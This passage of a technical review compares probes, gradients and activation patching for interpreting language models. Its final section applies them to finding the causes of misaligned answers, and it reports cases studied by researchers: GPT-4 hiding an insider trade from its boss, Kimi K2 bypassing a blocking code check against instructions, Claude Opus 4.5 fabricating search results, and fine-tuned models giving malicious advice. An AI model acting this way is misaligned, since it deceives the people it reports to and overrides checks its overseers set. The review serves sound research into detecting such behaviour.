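The Stein residual comes from curvature in the output. In the first example, the probe fits a straight line with slope 1 through the outputs −1 and 1. The derivative of $x^3$ is 3 at both points, because the curve is steep at the ends and flat in the middle. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations. It is also zero if the activations are Gaussian, by Stein's lemma, which also came up in the discussion of the Jacobian lens.

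The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's score correlates with something the edit doesn't change. In the second example, two units always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. On three prompts, the activations might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs of 1, 2 and 3. A probe on the first unit fits the outputs perfectly with a slope of 1, which implies that adding 1 to that unit will raise the output by 1. But the edit changes (2, 2) to (3, 2), and the output is still 2. The gradient is (0, 1), so the first-order effect of the edit (1, 0) is correctly 0.

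The probe's slope comes entirely from the second unit, which the regression omits. Across prompts, a rise of 1 in the first unit comes with a rise of 1 in the second, so the probe's pattern (as opposed to its filter) is (1, 1). The term $C$ is the gradient times the difference between this pattern and the edit:

$$(0, 1) \cdot \big[(1, 1) - (1, 0)\big] = 1.$$

If the edit had added 1 to both units, the probe would have been right.

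Methods for scoring input features face the same choice. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, but computing them requires choosing what replaces a feature that hasn't been added yet. Suppose that $X$ averages 0 and is 3 on this input. If the missing unit takes values drawn independently of the other, the first unit gets a score of 0 and the second a score of 3. If it takes the values that usually accompany the other unit, each gets 1.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that these two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

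Features in a sparse autoencoder are far from independent. Guo and colleagues estimated how well other directions in the activation predict each selected feature's score. In every model, those directions accounted for over 98% of the variance in the median feature's score. Changing one score while holding everything else fixed is therefore very unlike the changes that occur between ordinary prompts.

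The edit–gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. In the third example, zeroing the unit changes nothing when its value is 0 and lowers it by 2 when its value is 2. The gradient is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, but averaging the products gives −1, because the larger edit occurs on the prompt with the larger gradient. Steering has no such term because it adds the same vector on every prompt.

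In the third example, the actual effect of zeroing the unit is −0.5, as the probe implies. The first-order effect is twice as large because the curve flattens as the unit falls to 0. The formula's three terms explain how a probe differs from a gradient, but the gradient can itself misestimate the effect of the edit.

### The size of the gap in language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving the last letter of a word, arithmetic and indirect object identification. They chose features using FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature helps predict the output while allowing for correlations between features. They used 7,063 prompts for this and 1,755 others to measure effects.

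For steering with the chosen features, the first-order effect was typically 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The Stein residual was typically 58% to 92% as large as the coefficient and the omitted-variable term 41% to 59%, so both curvature and correlated directions contribute to the disagreement.

Regressions on small groups of prompts are noisy, and noise alone could make the coefficients too large. To check this, Guo and colleagues simulated results in which every true coefficient equalled the first-order effect. The typical simulated ratio was between 7% and 23%. In every model, all 20,000 simulated ratios were higher than the observed one, so the gap in size is well supported.

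The evidence that probes get the sign of steering effects wrong is much weaker. The coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of the features, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. The signs differed in 27 of the 141 cases where both numbers were clearly different from zero.

Another problem is that ablation removes a feature at every position after the first, while the probe reads only the last. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe implied almost no change for about 30% to 37% of the features, even though their first-order effect was not negligible. Almost none of these features ever fired at the last position. Averaging the score over all positions fixed the missed effects, but the new probes still overstated the effects considerably.

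### Predicting real interventions

For very small steering steps, the gradient's predictions were almost perfect. They were closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was for all 380 features tested, which Guo and colleagues had chosen for their large coefficients. This accuracy is unsurprising, because a derivative is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

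Larger steps are a better test. When Guo and colleagues increased each FDFI-selected feature by its maximum activation, the gradient had the right sign for 95% to 98% of features and the probe coefficient for 65% to 83%. At five times the maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of features. It was still closer than the coefficient in at least 95% of cases, but the coefficients were so large that predicting no effect would often have been closer than the coefficient too.

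They also set individual features to zero on separate prompts. The gradient predictions here used each prompt's own gradient, as attribution patching does.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
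| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement of 17% to 35% looks worse than chance, partly because the scoring counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last position. The correlations are a fairer comparison. They also show that the gradient predicted the sizes of the effects in the Gemma models much less reliably than its sign agreement suggests.

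The ranking of features can mislead. For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first of 39 left the probability almost the same, at 0.353. Zeroing the feature that it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this edit was a quarter as large as the first. The gradient closely predicted both changes.

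Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the gradient-based selection to beat FDFI. In the same example, a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, they zeroed ten features at once in two separate edits, one with features chosen by FDFI and the other with features chosen by gradients. The summed gradients predicted that both edits would raise the probability of "Italian", but both lowered it.

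### Choosing features with gradients

A gradient could predict the effects of given features well without being the best way to choose them. Guo and colleagues therefore used part of the data to select up to ten features per task with each of several methods. They then zeroed each set as a whole and measured the effect on the remaining data. In all 28 combinations of model and task, across the four models, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient.

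The comparison with FDFI was much closer. The gradient sets had larger effects in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. In Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average. A purely observational method can therefore choose features about as well as gradients do, even though its scores do not predict how large the effects are.

Gradients lost most of their advantage when the edits were large. Guo and colleagues counted how often each method's top-ranked feature, among those selected by FDFI, was the one with the strongest steering response. With steps equal to the maximum activation, the gradient identified that feature in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the FDFI score and 1 for the probe coefficient. Random choice would have identified it in about 3. With steps five times the maximum activation, the gradient identified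 it in only 5.

### Gradients of a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report results that seem to favour probes. They trained two classifiers, a linear probe and a small neural network, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from sparse autoencoder features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They then scored the features with integrated gradients, the gradient times the feature's difference from a baseline, and SHAP, a family of methods for calculating Shapley values.

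The scores were tested by steering with each of 116 features at the last token and measuring the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table shows how well the scores' rankings of the features matched the size and direction of the measured changes. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
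|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Linear probe, all three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Neural-network probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural-network probe, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural-network probe, gradient × difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The probe's weights were clearly the best guide to direction. But the gradients in this study are derivatives of the probe's output, while the test measures GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup deliberately, to learn whether the scores are informative about the language model itself. All the scores in the table therefore depend only on activations and sentiment labels and contain no information about GPT-2's later layers, so the non-identification result applies to the gradient scores as much as to the weights. The study does not test attribution patching, which takes the gradient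 through the language model.

The poor result for direction probably has a simple cause, at least for the linear probe. Its gradient is the same for every sentence, so all three attribution methods reduce to the same formula. Averaged over sentences, feature $j$ gets the score

$$w_j \left(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j\right),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation on the 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average on 100 baseline sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise. Suppose that the weight is 2 and the test average is 0.31. With a baseline average of 0.30 the score is 0.02, and with 0.32 it is −0.02. Multiplying by this difference can therefore turn a useful sign into a nearly random one.

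The scores for individual sentences fit this explanation. When a feature is active in a sentence, its activation is usually above the baseline average, so the score normally has the same sign as the weight. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated only active features, the linear probe's scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. Among active features, the individual scores were no better than the averaged scores at predicting the size of the effect. They were much better when inactive features were included, but only because ablating an inactive feature does nothing and the averaged scores do not show which features are active.

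The correlation of 0.256 between attribution scores and effect sizes could be partly due to activation size. Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled each feature's edit in proportion to its usual activation, and attribution scores also tend to be larger for features with large activations.

The study used one model, one layer and one task. In a repeat of the test with ten random samples of 20 features, none of the individual correlations remained significant after correction across all the samples. But samples of 20 have little statistical power, and the linear probe's weights still had an average correlation of 0.320 with direction.

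### Agreement between methods

In the neural-network experiment, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times difference, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times difference. None correlated above 0.28 with the size of the effect, and all three correlated slightly negatively with its direction.

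Agreement between the methods is weak evidence here because they explain the same probe, use the same activations and compare them with the same baseline. A fault in any of these affects all the scores in a similar way. For the linear probe, the three methods agree perfectly because they calculate the same formula, and they would agree even if the probe had learned something irrelevant to GPT-2.

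Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods may disagree because one is inaccurate, because they use different baselines, or because they measure different things. In the $(X, X)$ example, the probe and the gradient disagree even though each measures its own quantity exactly.

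Agreement means more when the methods use different information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely the decoder direction lined up with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", this time taken through the language model. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though this was well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

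They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Features that ranked highly on both lists had about twice the effect of those at the top of either list alone. In a sample of 800 statements, ablation changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes do not mean that ablation made the model honest.

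### Whether intervention tests favour gradients

Judging scores by interventions may seem to guarantee that gradients do best, since a gradient estimates the effect of an intervention. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, raise the general issue for scores given to input words. One common method scores each word by how much the output changes when that word alone is removed. This method must get a perfect result on a test that removes single words and checks whether larger scores go with larger changes. Zhou and Shah add that for any method, someone can devise a test on which it gets the best score, for example by measuring how close other explanations are to that method's own.

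The objection is right about very small steering steps, where the gradient was almost certain to do better. It also partly applies to the comparison of feature sets, because Guo and colleagues chose the gradient sets to maximize estimated effect and then compared effect sizes, whereas selecting features by correlation does not maximize effect size. A larger effect is also not necessarily more useful.

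But gradient scores do not succeed in every intervention test. The gradient can fail on larger edits, as it did at five times the maximum activation. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, features with the largest gradients did slightly worse than those closest to the probe's direction. Their gradient ranking ignored how active the features were, so it could favour features like unit B in the three-unit example. The most effective set came from a probe ranking that took activations into account. The comparison did not include activation times gradient, the natural estimate for ablation, so it does not show that probes are generally better for this purpose.

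A test also needs to match the claim. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared three standard tests of faithfulness, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by what the explanation claims and how people will use it. If the claim is that steering with a feature will change an answer, then steering with it is the appropriate test, and the result is valid even though this test favors gradient scores.

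Many uses of probes involve no such claim. Someone monitoring a model may want to know only whether an internal state reliably indicates a certain behaviour. In the $(X, X)$ example, the first unit predicts the output perfectly on every ordinary prompt, and a monitor that ignored it because its gradient is zero would lose that information. The probe's slope also describes ordinary variation correctly, because a prompt on which the first unit is higher by 1 has an output higher by 1.

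Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. For a claim about prediction, they ask for accuracy on new data, a comparison with other predictors given the same information, and checks for confounding. For a claim about a feature's role in the model's computation, they require interventions with suitable controls. A probe is therefore the better tool for detecting a property on inputs like those in its training data, and no ablation is needed to show this. It may still fail on new kinds of input, such as a prompt that changes the first unit but not the second.

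## How far interventions can settle a disagreement

When a probe and a gradient disagree about a component, researchers usually patch the component and measure the change in the output. Most comparisons so far have treated that change as the correct answer, but it is the effect of one particular edit, which may not be what the probe and the gradient disagreed about.

### Self-repair

Suppose an attention head reads from three positions. The first two each hold the value 1, and the third holds 0. The head's output is the average of the three values, weighted by attention. The table shows what happens when we lower one or both of the first two attention scores from 5 to −5.

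| Attention scores | Weights after the softmax | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.997 |
| −5, 5, 0 | 0.000, 0.993, 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −5, −5, 0 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | 0.013 |

When two positions have the same value, lowering the attention score of one moves its weight to the other, so the output barely changes. Patching each score separately would suggest that neither matters, although lowering both removes almost the whole output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

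The gradient has the same blind spot. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k).$$

In the example, $g$ is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third. The first two cancel, which leaves $0.498 \times 0.003 \times 1$, or about 0.002. Averaging the gradient along the path of a single patch would not help, because it would only estimate that patch's small effect more accurately.

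Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. Other parts of a transformer can compensate too. Backup heads may take over from an ablated head, and layer normalization scales up the remaining components when an ablation shrinks the residual stream.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged and makes three changes to the backward pass. The first recomputes the softmax with all the attention scores halved, which flattens the weights. In the example, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the formula gives 0.019, which is about eleven times the original gradient but still well below the joint effect.

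GIM also holds the normalization factors constant, as relevance patching does, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if $X = 3$, the product of $4X$ and $5X$ is 180. Setting $X$ to zero therefore changes the product by 180, but the gradient times $X$ is 360, so halving the gradient gives the correct effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this correction is too coarse for a component that feeds mainly one of the two factors.

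GIM averaged 2.13 on the MIB benchmark's circuit performance score across 11 model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. For three of these combinations, the benchmark also has results for circuits chosen by actually patching each edge. GIM scored higher than these circuits in two combinations (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85) and slightly lower in the third (2.24 against 2.30). Exact measurements of single edges can therefore produce worse circuits than rough estimates of joint effects. GIM was about level with EAP-IG on MIB's other measure, which is how far a circuit's behaviour deviates from the full model's.

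The softmax correction may account for only a small part of the improvement. When Edin and colleagues scored input words on a set of yes-or-no questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, comprehensiveness was 0.72 with or without that correction, but it fell below 0.5 without either of the other two corrections.

### Why GIM can be both better and worse

Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, GIM's error on the five most important heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's top five included 24% of the true top five on average, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

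These results are compatible with GIM's success on MIB because the two tests measure different things. Zhang and Wang compare each score with the effect of patching one component. In the three-position example that effect is −0.003, so a method that gives either attention score a large value is wrong by this test. MIB instead replaces everything outside the circuit at once. A method that scores both redundant positions near zero may leave both out of the circuit, which then no longer produces the output.

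In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching, at 2.6% against 4.4% for heads and 31.4% against 35.2% for neurons. That test apparently covers components with effects of every size, whereas the main comparison covers only the five largest effects. Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM as a change to the softmax's backward pass and don't mention GIM's other two changes, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap in the main comparison.

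Edin and colleagues themselves say that the right target depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that an edit moves all the redundant attention scores together. If an edit moves only one of them, the ordinary patching effect is the correct prediction.

### Effects that depend on other components

Self-repair is one way a component's effect can depend on the state of the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of dependence is built into ordinary patching. An AND gate is enough to demonstrate it.

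Suppose the output is 1 if components A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Both are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered prompt. Putting A's altered activation into the normal run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removing A has an effect of 1. Putting A's normal activation into the altered run leaves the output at 0, because B is still 0, so restoring A has an effect of 0.

The difference between the two effects is the interaction. With $Y(A, B)$ for the output, it is

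$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0),$$

which for the AND gate is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. An OR gate, whose output is 1 if either component is 1, gives the opposite result.

| Gate | Effect of restoring A | Interaction | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 0 |

B has the same effects as A, so removing each component separately from the AND gate gives effects that add up to 2, although removing both lowers the output by only 1.

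Gradients do not resolve the difference. We can write the AND gate as the product $AB$, whose slope with respect to A is B. That slope is 1 in the normal run and 0 in the altered run, so attribution patching predicts the effects of both patches exactly, but scores A as important in the normal run and unimportant in the altered run.

In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information around the component that a researcher patches, and later layers combine that information with the component's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between them is the product of the change in the component, the change in what bypasses it, and the average curvature that couples them. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are similar, and zero when the later layers respond linearly.

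The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. Each altered prompt used three different names, so no name appeared twice.

| Head and role | Restoring it | Interaction | Removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, copies the answer | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| L8H6, steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
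| L5H5, helps detect the repetition | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L4H11, helps detect the repetition | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7th) |

Attribution patching's rank of 27th for L4H11 was much too low if we judge the head by removal, but by restoration it is unimportant.

### Why the remedies fail

Ranking heads by the effect of restoring them leaves out the interaction, but restoring a head that detects repeated names has little effect in a prompt without a repeated name. All nine heads that help detect the repetition rank in the top 26 by removal, compared with only L5H5 by restoration.

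Another option is to make the prompts more alike. When the altered prompt only swaps the two names, the rank correlation between removal and restoration rises from 0.51 to 0.92. But four of those nine heads, including L5H5, then fall out of the top 26 under removal. The change eliminates both the interaction and the evidence of what these heads do.

Even when heads are patched in groups, the measured effect of one group can depend on whether another is intact. Ablating the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. Testing every possible group would capture all such interactions, but 144 heads have far too many subsets to test.

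Even measuring each head's interaction doesn't identify the other heads involved. L10H10 has an interaction of −0.37, but it doesn't seem to duplicate the name movers, the heads that copy the answer, because ablating all three barely changes its effect. The same ablation raises the effect of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction is only −0.07. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions as evidence about the mechanism instead of trying to eliminate them.

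Researchers cannot always infer an interaction between two components by patching one at a time. Suppose A feeds B, so that B normally equals A, and both are 0 on the normal prompt. Patching only A gives states where A and B are equal, such as (1, 1), while patching only B gives states where A is 0, such as (0, 3). The outputs $A + B$ and $A + B + A(B - A)$ are identical in all of these states. Setting A to 1 and B to 3 together distinguishes them, because the first formula gives 4 and the second gives 6.

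Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan use this argument in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) to motivate a test that also runs the missing combinations. They measured a name mover head's effect in GPT-2 Small before and after changing one of the earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, but the comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

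This near-additivity does not contradict the large interactions in the table, because Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output by hand. That blocks the earlier head's main route of influence, which is to change where the name mover attends. Their result suggests that the outputs of these two kinds of head combine almost additively once both are fixed. They also tried to predict the interaction with a cubic formula fitted to single patches. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 logits for assuming no interaction.

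### Activations the model never produces

Changing one component while holding the rest of the network fixed can create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce, as in the earlier example of two units that are always equal. The output correctly shows how the network responds to that combination, but that response may play no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

The risk is greater when researchers edit a single direction within an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

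$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The first unit tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second is strongly connected to the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

The activations are (3, 0, 3) in a run with $x = 3$ and (1, 0, 1) in a run with $x = 1$. Patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the first run into the second produces (2, 1, 1). The output is then $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as when $x = 3$, even though the direction doesn't include the third unit. This happens because the difference in the first unit switches on the second, which is inactive on every real input.

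This direction would also pass a probe and a gradient test. Its projection tracks the input perfectly because of the first unit, and the output has a non-zero slope along it because of the second. All three kinds of evidence agree, but the network normally sends the signal by another route. Checking the size of the edit would not reveal the problem either, because the edit is only half as long as the natural difference between the two activations.

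Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the intended effect when patched, to look for information about the order of the names in IOI prompts. They then split each direction into two parts, one of which lies in the null space of a later weight matrix, meaning that the matrix turns it into zero. The percentages measure how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the average preference reverses.

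| What the patch replaces | Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the null-space part of the direction has no effect alone, but removing it destroys most of the direction's effect, as we would expect if that part supplies the variation that activates a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect when its null-space part is removed. So does a direction that Makelov and colleagues found from the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, without training on patches. Its effect reached 111.5%.

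The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing a layer's weights, even when patching provides no evidence that the layer stores that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a result an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2024 reply by Wu and others, who argue that these effects can still be meaningful. The question is difficult because the toy network can also be described without any dormant pathway. We can write the activation of the first two units, $(x, 0)$, as the sum of $(x/2, x/2)$ and $(x/2, -x/2)$. The first part contributes $x$ to the output and the second contributes $-x$. In this description, the patch changes one of two real signals that normally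 cancel.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions of the toy network are equivalent, but they object that the cancelling account would require almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain a perfectly balanced pair of signals, which they find implausible. This seems a good reason to doubt that the MLP direction is part of the normal mechanism, but the patch itself cannot provide that reason.

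### What a patch can decide

An intervention settles a disagreement when both sides predict the effect of the same edit on the same output, such as whether steering with a feature will raise or lower the probability of an answer.

For the AND gate, however, we already know the output for every combination of A and B, so no further experiment could tell us whether A's importance is 1 or 0. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs the effect of removing A, while someone who wants to produce it on the altered prompt needs the effect of restoring A. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that patching effects depend on the chosen intervention and output measure. Choosing between single and joint edits also determines which question we are answering.

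Some disagreements between probes and gradients are also of this kind. For the two units that are always equal, patching one would give a result that matches the gradient and not the probe, but only because the patch and the gradient both measure the effect of changing one unit alone.

A successful patch is not enough to show that the model normally uses a direction. Researchers can also check whether the direction still works without its null-space part, and whether the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs. Comparing the direction's effect with that of patching the whole component is less decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, had a larger effect than replacing the entire activation.

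## Finding what caused a misaligned answer

In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then kept the tip out of its report to a fictional boss. A probe or a sparse autoencoder might show that the model's activations contained the concept of concealment while it wrote the report. A claim about intent goes further than this claim about content, because it implies that the model left out the tip in order to mislead its boss.

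Behaviour alone does not establish what caused a misaligned answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the machine trades and does not admit it, but nothing in the machine selects that combination for its effect on anyone.

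Alarming behaviour in real models often has an innocent explanation too, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. The model had apparently mistaken the claims for a prompt injection, a kind of attack hidden in the text a model reads, which it had been trained to ignore.

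A claim that an aim caused an answer has four parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model represents the aim.
2. That representation contributed to this particular answer.
3. The same aim guides what the model does in varied situations.
4. No simpler description, such as a tone, a topic or a habit, explains the same evidence.

### Which methods bear on each part

Activation-based methods can show that a model represents an aim, but a feature's label is a poor guide to whether the model does. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested models in a game that rewards lying and found that features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive while the models lied.

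A model can also represent an intention without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that a linear probe could read the user's intent in all six models tested, even when the user never stated it, but three of the models did not act on that intent by default. The same gap between representing and acting could exist for a model's own aims.

Gradients are more useful for testing whether a representation contributed to an answer, because they estimate what would happen without it, and an ablation can then check the estimate. Reading activations seems to help much less. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with tools that read the other model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, than with the transcript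 alone. They also warn that a representation of past deception, recorded after the model has acted, may be very different from an intent to deceive.

Researchers have to vary the situation to show that an aim guides a system's actions across situations. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is guaranteed. For example, GPT-4 tells a user who is having a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when an ambulance is already on its way, then it intended the user to call one.

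Shkolnikov proposes a similar test for the trading experiment, which compares falsely denying a trade, which protects the model's gains, with falsely admitting to one, which brings no advantage. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood is probably sensitive to the benefit of misleading someone. Shkolnikov measures this preference from the logits, since random sampling can produce a lie to which the model assigned a low probability.

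*Model Incrimination* applied this kind of reasoning to a coding task in which the language model Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes took a shortcut. A check blocked the model's change because the code already contained errors, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check without fixing them, against its instructions. This rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which we would expect if the model was avoiding work. When the model could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking a shortcut. The evidence supports laziness as the cause, but not an aim to deceive. Gradients and activations could add to such a study by showing whether the same feature is active and affects the model's behavior in each version of the task.

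The hardest part of using either method is ruling out simpler explanations. A large gradient shows that a direction affects the answer, but not what the direction represents. A probe for "deception" may instead have learned to detect a tone that often accompanies it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes studies of AI scheming for describing models as having beliefs and desires without ruling out simpler accounts. We can usually guess an animal's drives, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often uncertain about both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Many combinations of the two would then fit the same behaviour.

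### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because it produces answers that look malicious. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from training GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

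To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Steering fine-tuned models away from these features reduced their misalignment.

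The strongest feature had the tenth-largest increase in activation. It responds most to speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Only three of the other nine features ranked in the top 100, and the lowest ranked 573rd. The activation ranking greatly narrowed the search, but steering tests were needed to find the features that mattered.

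Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, along with that persona's other behaviour. This would explain why the misalignment is so broad, but a persona is not necessarily an aim. Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm, some only loosely, including "sarcastic advice" and "scathing review".

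The toxic persona feature can serve as a warning sign whether or not it causes misalignment. In the study, the change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which behavioural tests still found no misalignment.

Features that become less active can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Restoring the feature that fell furthest, an "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model. But suppressing many of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect on the original model. Restoring a feature can therefore correct misalignment even if losing that feature would not have been enough to cause it.

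### Attribution within one model

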